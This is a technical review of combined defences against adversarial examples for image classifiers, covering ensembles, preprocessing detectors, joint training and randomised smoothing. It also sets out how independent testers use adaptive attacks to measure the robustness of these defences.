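The formula applies when an attack has to get past both layers. In a majority vote, the attack has to fool more than half of the members. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the vote's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of members if they fail independently. If an attack fools each member 30% of the time, it fools a majority of five members 16% of the time and a majority of 21 members 2.6% of the time. Adding members helps only if each one resists the attack more than half the time. Undefended networks fail on almost every image under a white-box attack, so adding more of them gives little protection.

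### Fixed inputs and adaptive attackers

The co-failure formula applies to a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker who optimises against the whole stack can succeed more often than it predicts. If 9% of the possible changes to an image breach both layers, an attacker who tries 50 unrelated changes has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Following gradients is usually much faster than guessing.

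A stack can also be stronger than separate attacks on its layers suggest. One layer might fail only when a patch of the image gets brighter, and the other only when the same patch gets darker. An attacker could then breach either layer alone on every image but never both at once. A preprocessor also changes the image before the core model receives it, so the core model's failures on unprocessed images may not predict much about its failures inside the stack.

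Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements: attacking each layer on its own, running the same inputs through every layer, and attacking the assembled system. Only the last measures what the whole system can withstand. When they tested a stack of safeguards around a language model, they could not tell the overlap between different layers' failures apart from the overlap between repeat runs of one attack.

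### Feature squeezing

The best-known test of stacked image defences is *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), in which He, Wei and colleagues attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and measured each change to an image by its L2 distance, on pixel values from 0 to 1. By this measure, a defence is stronger if it forces the attacker to make larger changes. For each dataset, they drew 100 random test images and discarded any that the classifier already misclassified.

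Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed earlier that year, uses simple preprocessing to detect adversarial examples. It runs the classifier on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with reduced colour depth, and a copy smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing colour depth should remove small changes to many pixels, and the median filter should remove large changes to a few pixels.

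The detector then compares the three sets of class probabilities. It adds up the absolute differences between each pair of sets and flags the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original image but 0.3 and 0.7 on the smoothed copy, the total is 1.2. The best threshold on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, was 0.3076, so the detector would flag this image. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy at telling ordinary images from attacked ones, but the attacks in that test were not designed to evade the detector.

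To defeat it, the attacker needs the classifier to give the same wrong answer on all three versions. He and colleagues ran two copies of the network side by side, one on the original image and one on the smoothed copy, and used the gradients of both. Rounding the colours provides no useful gradient, so they simply checked whether each candidate also got past that part of the detector. Their attacks succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

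| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Reduced colour depth alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combined detector required 23% more distortion than fooling reduced colour depth alone. A distortion of 4.76, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, would change each pixel by 17% of its range, so He et al. understate it when they describe it as very small.

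On CIFAR-10, the figure of 0.945 for reduced colour depth alone probably overstates the strength of that layer, because the search probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. An image that gets past the detector has to produce similar outputs with and without reduced colour depth, so it will usually fool the classifier in both cases. The attack on reduced colour depth alone should therefore have found changes about as small as the 0.601 found against the combination. The combination's lower figure doesn't show that adding the filter made the defence weaker.

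The combined detector made attacks on CIFAR-10 harder than they were without a defence. Successful attacks changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.601, above the usual bound of 0.5, so some of them would not have counted under that bound. Spread evenly across an image, a change of that size is only about three steps out of 255 per colour value. The detector also gave the attacked images a lower average suspicion score than the originals, 0.168 compared with 0.225.

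### Specialists and unrelated detectors

An ensemble combines the answers of several models into one. Abbasi and Gagné proposed an ensemble of one generalist, which chooses among all classes, and two specialists per class. One specialist learns the classes that its class is most often mistaken for under attack, and the other learns the remaining classes. If the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and low agreement can be treated as a sign of an attack.

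He et al. chose a wrong class at random for each MNIST image and searched for a change that would make every relevant classifier output that class. They succeeded on all the images, with an average distortion of 2.50. They report that this is 81% more than a single classifier requires, but their baseline seems to be the 1.38 from their untargeted attack. Reaching a particular wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class, so part of the increase probably comes from targeting a specific class. For the 33 images whose target was a class commonly confused with the true one, the average distortion was 1.86.

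The third combination used three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar detector on the classifier's internal activations. Feinman and colleagues estimated how typical an image's features are in the classifier's final hidden layer. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three detectors flagged it.

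He et al. took the highest of the three detector scores and treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class alongside the ten in CIFAR-10. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack could then search for an image that would be assigned to a wrong CIFAR-10 class instead of the adversarial one. The attack's average distortion rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, which was still too small to see.

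They also made adversarial examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

| Examples made to evade | Evade Gong | Evade Metzen | Evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing against examples made for Gong's or Metzen's detectors. Those two each catch about half of the examples made for the other, so using both would be worthwhile against fixed inputs. However, an attacker who targeted all three detectors together still evaded them, with only 0.07 of extra distortion.

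With at most 100 images per test, a transfer rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The distortion averages have no measure of spread, so small differences between them mean little. The attacks succeeded on every image, so the main result doesn't depend on such differences. That result does depend on the choice of components, which were all weak against adaptive attacks on their own, and none of the combinations included an adversarially trained core model.

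### Many weak defences

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATHENA* that earlier combinations failed because they were too small. ATHENA trains up to 72 classifiers on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-100, each on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or noise removal, and combines their answers by voting or averaging. A change tuned to fool one classifier should often lose its effect under another's transformation.

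In their first tests, Meng and colleagues built random ensembles of two to 14 classifiers on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with examples made for an undefended network. Under one Carlini-Wagner setting, the error rate of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew. In most cases, ensembles that mixed different transformations also did better than those that used only rotations or only shifts.

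They measure diversity as the number of images that the weakest member gets right minus the number that all members get right. If three members correctly classify 60, 70 and 80 of 100 images, and all three are right on 40, the diversity is 20. This measure ignores the images that every member gets wrong, which matter most in a stack. It also tends to rise as the ensemble grows, because adding a member can lower the number of images that all members get right but can't raise it. The link they found between ensemble size and diversity is therefore partly built into the measure.

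ATHENA's advantage shrank as the attacker learned more:

- **Attacks made for an undefended network.** In one test, averaging the members' outputs gave an error rate of 34.64%, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained network. At the strongest settings of four attacks, though, another defence did better than ATHENA by two to four points.
- **Attacks through queries.** Attackers who could see only the system's answers needed changes 1.4 to 16 times as large as for an undefended network, measured by L2 distance. ATHENA had 12 members in this test.
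- **Attacks with full access.** A greedy attack, which targeted one member after another, fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images under a tight limit on distortion and on 71.8% under the loosest limit.

The loosest limit allowed very visible changes, with an average distortion of 22% of the size of the image, or about 28 steps per colour value for an image of medium brightness. Each attack took 34 seconds, 170 times as long as one on the undefended network. Such visible changes and long attack times would deter some attackers, but the low success rate under the tight limit is weak evidence of robustness because the greedy attack used single FGSM steps against individual members. PGD on the combined output would be the more natural test.

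Meng and colleagues tried a stronger method, which averages gradients over the members and over random transformations. It succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more members, without needing larger changes to the input. But its random transformations were rotations, noise and shifts, a much narrower set than ATHENA uses. They also report that a detector adapted from Feinman's caught 89.8% of their white-box attacks on MNIST, but those attacks were not designed to evade it.

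Adding more layers does not reliably help, even against attackers who don't account for them. *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, 2024) turned 33 input transformations into detectors that work like feature squeezing and tested them alone and in combination. Against PGD examples made for an undefended Inception v3, 32% of the combinations caught fewer than half of the examples, and 9% caught none. Some of these weak combinations used five or more transformations.

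The strength of the transformations mattered more than their number. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, pairs of weak transformations caught 30% to 42% of the adversarial examples on average, while pairs of strong ones caught at least 94%. Combinations of three strong transformations caught nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues recommend such combinations as a lightweight defence, but they give no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flags every image would also catch every attack. Most of their attacks also targeted the classifier alone. Feature squeezing had passed the same kind of test before He and colleagues broke it.

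### Choosing among defences at random

A system can also keep several defences and choose one at random for each input. Suppose each of two defences has 40% accuracy under attacks aimed at it and 80% under attacks aimed at the other. Choosing each half the time gives 60% accuracy whichever one the attacker targets. But an attack aimed at both might leave each with 45% accuracy, and random choice would then give 45% too.

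Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, applied this idea to defences that include adversarial training, random transformations and unusual architectures. They found that adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time on average, far less overlap than between Gong's and Metzen's detectors. They then treated the choice of defence as a game. They tabulated the accuracy of every defence, or voting group of defences, under every attack, and used a standard optimisation method to find the probabilities of choosing each option that give the highest guaranteed average accuracy.

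The attacker knows all the defences and can combine their gradients, using expectation over transformation (EOT) for the random ones. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ bound of 0.031, the mixture had 63% accuracy under attack, compared with 45% for the best single defence, and 96.2% accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 11% to 24.5%.

This is the best evidence here for combining defences, because the attacks targeted several defences at once. The 63% still probably overstates robust accuracy, because it is the average accuracy under the single most successful attack, not the share of images classified correctly under every attack. An attacker who can resubmit an image also gets several chances to meet a vulnerable defence. Such results depend heavily on how well the attack fits the system. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted their combined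 attack to a voting detector, the attack's success rate rose by 50% on CIFAR-10.

### Training members to fail differently

Designers can train ensemble members to differ. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), from 2019, encourages members to disagree about which wrong classes are most likely. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes the calculation, which removes the correct class from each member's probabilities, rescales the rest to length 1, and computes a score from the volume spanned by the resulting vectors. The score is zero if two members both give "cat" 8% and "dog" 2%, and 0.78 if one of them swaps those figures. An attack that pushes one member towards "cat" should then be less likely to push the other there too.

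Later methods try more directly to give members different weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists several, including GAL, which reduces the overlap between members' adversarial examples, and DVERGE, which isolates the fragile features that each member relies on. Some methods train members to have gradients that point in different directions because, according to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), members with the same gradient direction will share more adversarial examples.

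Differences in gradient direction between ensemble members may not help much under an L∞ bound. Suppose one member uses only the left half of an image and another only the right half. Their gradients are at right angles, but an attacker can change every value by up to 8 steps, so fooling both members is as easy as fooling either one. Under an L2 bound, the attacker has to divide a fixed total change between the two halves, and dividing it evenly leaves about 71% of the full change for each. An L∞ attacker has to choose between members only if their gradients conflict on the same pixels.

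A direct test is to count how often one adversarial example fools every member at once. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports this figure separately from the average success rate per member. If an attack fools each of three members on half the images, it might fool all three at once on half the images or on none, and the average would be the same.

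Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each network in an ensemble a different task. Each class has a 16-bit code, and each of the 16 networks predicts one bit. One network might separate cats, ships and trucks from the other classes, while another separates out cats and birds. The system chooses the class whose code is closest to the predicted bits. Any two codes differ in at least eight places, so the system can tolerate up to three wrong bits.

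An earlier defence of this type had claimed 57.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but an adaptive attack cut this to under 5%. Its networks shared many of their layers, and its output stage masked the gradient. Philippon and Gagné removed the masking operations during their attacks and varied how many networks shared layers. The table shows accuracy under their strongest L∞ attack at a bound of 0.031:

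| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of 16 networks | 90.9% | about 0% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by four networks | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 16 bits, layers shared by two networks | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 87.5% | 23.6% |

Sharing layers removed most of the protection, which is good evidence that members need to be independent to resist a common attack. Adding members did not help by itself. The 64-bit system can correct 15 wrong bits but was slightly less robust than the 16-bit one, probably because its networks' tasks were more similar to each other.

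Philippon and Gagné then trained each of the 16 networks on adversarial examples made for that network. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 80.7%. Both figures are still lower than those for Mądry and colleagues' single adversarially trained network. That network is larger than any of the 16, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect diversity to replace a robust core model.

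## Training the layers to work together

A preprocessor and a classifier can weaken each other when they are trained separately. The classifier may never have been trained on processed inputs, and the preprocessor may never have been trained against attacks on the combined system. Training them together fixes much of this, but the largest published gains still need stronger tests. Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness, but only against small changes to the input.

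### Three ways to join a preprocessor and a classifier

Let g be a preprocessor with parameters φ, and f a classifier with parameters θ. The simplest way to join them is to put the preprocessor in front of a finished classifier. A fixed step such as JPEG needs no training. A learned preprocessor trains beforehand to restore damaged images:

min over φ of E [ distance(g_φ(x + δ), x) ]

Here δ is either random noise or an attack on the classifier alone. The gradient of this loss updates only the preprocessor.

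The designer can instead retrain the classifier on processed inputs:

min over θ of E [ L(f_θ(g(x)), y) ]

The gradient passes from the loss back through the classifier and stops at the preprocessor, which stays fixed. The classifier adapts to the blurred or noisy images the preprocessor produces, so its accuracy on clean inputs recovers, but the training includes no adversarial examples.

The third way applies the min-max objective of adversarial training to the whole system:

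min over φ and θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(g_φ(x + δ)), y) ]

Gradients pass from the loss back through the classifier and then the preprocessor, both to build the attack on the image and to update the parameters during training. The designer can update both layers or freeze one. A frozen classifier still passes gradients back, so the preprocessor can learn from the classifier's errors.

Updating every component of the defence takes a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) say that a 2022 method by Ryu and Choi was slow to train because it adversarially trained both the classifier and its purifier. If a purifier takes 100 denoising steps, a ten-step PGD attack has to run 1,000 denoising steps, forwards and backwards, for every training batch.

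The same objective works for parts inside the network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a ResNet-18 adversarially, then insert blocks that randomly blank out some of its features. Finally, they train the network and the blocks together, using attacks on the combined model.

### Why training can undo a random defence

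Retraining a classifier on randomly preprocessed inputs can remove the protection that the preprocessing provides. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that a random transformation protects a classifier only while the classifier is sensitive to it. If a classifier gives the same answer however a picture is rotated, rotating pictures at random before classification has no effect, and an attack on the undefended classifier works just as well on the defended one. A classifier that is sensitive to rotation, however, makes mistakes on ordinary rotated pictures. Training it on rotated pictures corrects those mistakes by making it less sensitive to rotation, which also removes the protection.

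The argument holds exactly only if the transformation never changes the classifier's output, even on adversarial inputs. Training on ordinary images doesn't guarantee this. A defence could therefore avoid the conflict if its randomness changed the output only on adversarial inputs, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a goal for future designs.

They prove the conflict for a simple problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier checks whether x is above zero. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift x by 1. The appendix to the paper works out the clean accuracy and the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. Multiplying the two gives accuracy under attack over all inputs:

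| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, same classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column. By that measure, noise helps at first, but retraining and voting then remove the benefit. Over all inputs, the noise never helps. It only makes the classifier get some inputs wrong before any attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attacker to change.

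With a weaker attacker, who can shift x by only 0.5, the same formulas give 69.1% accuracy over all inputs without a defence. Adding noise lowers this to 60.9%, retraining raises it to 63.8%, and voting returns it to 69.1%. In this case, learning to ignore the noise makes the system more robust. The proven conflict therefore depends partly on how robustness is measured, but the random defence looks even worse by the usual measure.

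### Tests of the conflict

Gao and colleagues tested the argument on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at an L∞ bound of 8/255. One defence was a reduced version of BaRT that applied up to six random transformations, including blurring, swirling and rounding colours, in a random order. It took a majority vote over 500 runs. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but the success rate of a 200-step PGD attack then rose to nearly 100%. The attack did not use EOT, so stronger tests were available.

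They also added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and tried to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class. The noise level below is a standard deviation on pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before training on noise | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
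| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The zeros in the fourth column reflect poor accuracy rather than a good defence. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so a classifier with 12.3% is useless, even though it is hard to steer towards a chosen class. Training made the attack more successful at every noise level, as expected from the argument above, but much of the protection seems to have remained, unlike with BaRT. At a noise level of 0.25, the trained classifier got 77.9% of clean images right, and the attack reached its target less than a third of the time.

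Many other random defences fail because they are not random enough to stop an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues had used 30,000 gradient computations per image to break random resizing and padding with EOT. Gao and colleagues broke it completely with 200 steps of plain PGD. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long attack averages over the draws even without EOT. EOT helped only against stronger randomness. With noise of 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded on 40.3% of images with EOT and 34.8% without.

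The appendix extends the argument to DiffPure. If its denoiser worked perfectly, the classifier would receive the same image as it would without DiffPure and would be no more robust. Gao and colleagues could not test this because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. Later attacks sharply lowered DiffPure's accuracy, which partly supports the argument.

### Training the classifier against every transformation at once

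Training on transformed images can add robustness if it includes attacks on the whole system. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) cut eight overlapping crops from each CIFAR-10 image, run the same network on all of them and average the outputs. During training, PGD searches for a single change to the full image that raises the total loss over all eight crops, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. The crops are fixed, so no randomness obscures the gradient.

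Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the new system raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 87.9% and accuracy under seven-step PGD from 49.7% to 54.4%. It follows the design of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.3%, compared with 45.8% for that network. These results predate AutoAttack, so the gain still needs to be tested against stronger attacks.

In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, accuracy under attack improved substantially only when the network was trained against attacks on all the crops at once. It reached 95.7%, compared with 93.4% for training against attacks on one crop at a time and 93.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Yao and colleagues suggest that attacks on separate crops pull the network in contradictory directions. On CIFAR-10, the network was almost as robust on a single crop, at 52.6% to 54.1%, as on all eight together.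 Most of the benefit therefore comes from training, so a developer who needs the classifier to run faster could use one crop.

### JATP: a preprocessor for a robust classifier

Training can also improve the preprocessor and leave the classifier unchanged. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, started from the finding that learned denoisers can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust. They say this happened because the denoisers were trained on attacks against the classifier alone and were easy to attack themselves. In one test, the attacked images differed from the originals by an average L1 distance (the sum of all the changes) of 7.51. Denoising increased the distance to 18.68, about two and a half times as large.

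Their method, joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP), repeats three steps:

1. Search within 8/255 for a change that moves the system's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image. The search ignores the label, to reduce overfitting to one kind of attack.
2. Run the attacked image through the preprocessor and the frozen classifier.
3. Update the preprocessor to bring its output closer to the clean image, improve the classification and restore the features.

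Zhou and colleagues trained the preprocessor with a ResNet-18 that had been adversarially trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, the system's accuracy was 79.00% on clean images and 43.25% under an AutoAttack aimed at both layers. Accuracy under attack was between 16% and 19% with three older denoisers, but it appears to have been 44.10% with the classifier alone.

They then moved the preprocessor to three other adversarially trained classifiers without retraining it. They also tried a version that had learned alongside a classifier whose parameters changed too. In each cell below, the first figure is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under 40-step PGD through both layers:

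| Classifier's training | No preprocessor | JATP | JATP, trained alongside a changing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.38% / 43.29% | 83.65% / 41.65% | 82.45% / 43.89% |
| MMA | 82.88% / 43.56% | 83.14% / 41.73% | 82.29% / 42.82% |
| MART | 78.19% / 48.54% | 79.25% / 46.75% | 77.89% / 48.29% |

JATP raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 1.8 points. The version in the last column came closer to the robustness of the classifiers without a preprocessor, and exceeded one of them by 0.6 points. These figures don't show how well that preprocessor works with the classifier it was trained with, which would be a fairer test of full joint training. On this evidence, JATP avoids most of the harm older denoisers caused, but it adds almost nothing to a robust classifier.

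### AToP: a purifier for an ordinary classifier

Lin and colleagues start from an undefended classifier, where a purifier has more room to help. Adversarial training on purification (AToP) begins with a generative model that already knows how to fill in missing parts of images. In the version that worked best, the system adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and hides a quarter of the image in small square patches. The purifier then rebuilds the picture. The training loss is:

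loss = original loss of the generative model + 0.1 × classification loss under attack

The original loss rewards realistic images that stay close to the input. The second term sends gradients through the frozen classifier into the purifier, which learns to avoid reconstructions that look realistic but are misclassified.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two purifiers, one built on an autoencoder and the other on a generative adversarial network (GAN), and ran AutoAttack with EOT. The classifier was an undefended WideResNet-28-10:

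| Test | Autoencoder, before → after | GAN, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 44.73% → 59.18% | 59.57% → 72.85% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 45.12% → 65.43% | 63.69% → 80.47% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38.48% → 40.23% | 38.89% → 43.55% |

The GAN version of AToP had 90.62% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, it reached 91.99% clean accuracy and 76.37% under AutoAttack, which would beat the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. But the AToP result is less reliable. Lin and colleagues attacked only 512 images, so the 76.37% is uncertain by nearly four percentage points either way. AutoAttack with EOT also overstated DiffPure's accuracy, and it could do the same here because AToP's purifier is random too.

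Lin and colleagues tested AToP on a smaller classifier using PGD with EOT under an L2 bound of 1.0. AToP raised accuracy against the 20-step attack from 63.09% to 68.75%. But the attack relied on BPDA, which is weak against a model that regenerates much of the image. The decisive test would use PGD, EOT and the purifier's real gradients at a bound of 8/255.

Another weakness is that AToP trains on single-step FGSM examples. When the system hid patches without adding noise, its accuracy was 91.99% under FGSM but 36.72% under 20-step PGD. The purifier evidently handled the attack it trained on much better than a stronger one. Adding noise closed most of that gap, though some of the improvement may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow.

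The gain in clean accuracy is easier to trust because measuring it doesn't depend on the quality of an attack. With noise and hidden patches, fine-tuning raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 system from 84.18% to 90.04%. A purifier that receives gradients from the classifier can learn which details the classifier needs. Using an adversarially trained classifier instead increased robustness further but lowered clean accuracy, so the usual trade-off reappears when both layers are hardened.

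AToP would be harder to apply to diffusion purifiers. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long.

### Randomised smoothing

In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about their paper, Gao and colleagues name randomised smoothing as the only exception to their findings against fully informed attackers. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change within a certain L2 distance of the image, called the certified radius:

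R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy of the input to the winning class. p must be above one half. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve.

If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. In the worst case, a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre separates the 90% of the cloud that gets the winning class from the other 10%. An attacker who moves the image 0.32 straight towards the boundary puts the centre of the cloud on it, which ties the vote. No other arrangement of the classes lets a shorter move succeed.

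The exact value of p is unknown, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a conservative lower bound. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the same class, p is above about 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.31. Certifying one image therefore takes thousands of runs of the classifier.

Training on noisy images helps smoothing. The better the classifier handles noise, the larger p becomes, and the larger the certified radius. This is consistent with the one-number example, where the best boundary was already at zero and voting could only restore it. An image classifier's boundary is much more complicated, and learning to ignore noise can push it away from the images.

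Salman and colleagues added adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their attack targets the average prediction over several noisy copies, and the classifier learns from the images it finds:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of −log( average over noise of f_θ(x + δ + noise)_y ) ]

The subscript y selects the probability of the correct class. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly, with a proof that no change to the image within a given distance alters the answer. On ImageNet, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at an L2 distance of 0.5, and from 37% to 45% at a distance of 1. An attack cannot lower these figures, so they are good evidence that noise and adversarial training can help each other.

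Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a denoiser between the noise and an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model that cleans each noisy copy in a single step before the vote. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so it also applies to the denoiser and classifier as one unit. Without retraining either part, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result from any method. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger classifier rather than from the denoiser.

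DiffPure uses the same kinds of parts, but it lacks the vote over many noisy copies that the proof requires. The proof adds running time and covers only a narrow threat model. The certified L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, alters each colour value by only about a third of one of its 255 steps. The usual ImageNet bound of 4/255 per colour value allows an L2 change of about 6, twelve times the certified distance.

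## Testing the assembled defence

Most hybrid defences have no proof of robustness, so a reported robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Independent testers using stronger attacks have usually measured much lower accuracy than the developers did. Where the core model was already adversarially trained, the added defences often did not improve robustness, and some made the system easier to fool.

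### Six steps

A tester can work in this order:

1. Measure the core model alone.
2. Remove one layer at a time and measure each version.
3. Attack the whole system.
4. Try adversarial examples made for other models, and attacks that use only the system's answers.
5. Check that the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist.
6. Check the saved adversarial examples with a separate script.

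The hybrid has to beat the core model's robust accuracy. If the core model has 55% and the hybrid 57%, the other layers of defence appear to add two points. Even that gain is doubtful. Both figures are upper bounds, and the hybrid's is more likely to be too high because the hybrid is harder to attack.

In the second step, a tester can remove preprocessing by switching it off, but removing adversarial training or an architectural change means training another network. If the core model was trained on processed images, switching off the preprocessor gives it unfamiliar inputs, which makes the preprocessor look more useful than it is. The tester therefore also needs a comparison with a copy of the core model trained on unprocessed images. Each version also needs its own attack.

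Attacking the whole system is the hardest step to get right. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. The developers of almost all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence using only known techniques. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The developers of twelve defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

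Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a plain gradient-based attack on the entire system, including any preprocessing, and adding complications only if that fails. A complex defence often depends on one or two components, and an attack aimed at those can be simpler and stronger. Preprocessing that rounds the input requires backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a usable gradient for the rounding step, while preprocessing that randomises the input requires expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws.

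They also warn against objectives that can improve while the attack gets no closer to success. Suppose an attack has to fool a classifier and get past a detector, and each has a score that drops below zero when the attack beats it. Minimising the sum of the scores favours a change that scores −8 and +3 (total −5) over one that scores −1 on both (total −2), even though only the second beats both parts. Minimising the larger score avoids this problem, because the larger score is below zero only when the attack beats both.

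The fourth step matters because layers that hide the gradient may not stop an attacker who doesn't need it. Square Attack uses the system's scores for each class, while RayS uses only the final label. If either does better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is too weak. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a larger bound fails to raise the success rate, or 100,000 random changes turn up an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed.

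An obvious way to attack the hybrid is to transfer adversarial examples made for its core model, but AutoAttack's default settings can spoil this test. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image, so if the core model is robust, most of the transferred images are clean. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found this fault in the tests of SODEF, a defence that takes a network trained with TRADES and adds a layer that solves a differential equation. The core model alone had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. Transferring AutoAttack's output to the hybrid gave 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. Transferring the altered images that came closest to fooling the core model gave 52.2%, a small loss.

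### Why AutoAttack cannot settle a hybrid's claim

RobustBench accepts only models that a standard attack can test reliably. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude three kinds of classifier, and most preprocessing layers turn a core model into one of them:

| Excluded property | Problem for standard attacks | Layers that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient with respect to the input | Gradient attacks get no direction, and gradient-free attacks are usually weaker | Colour-depth reduction, thermometer encoding |
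| Randomness | Gradients and answers differ from run to run | Random resizing, added noise, diffusion purification |
| Optimisation during classification | Gradients through the search are very costly or unusable | Defense-GAN and other purifiers that search for a cleaner image |

Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous. If the system classifies an attacked image correctly in seven runs out of ten, a tester could count it as 0.7 of a correct answer or as a failure. The first measures average performance, and the second measures performance against an attacker who can resubmit the image. A report on a randomised hybrid needs to state which one it uses.

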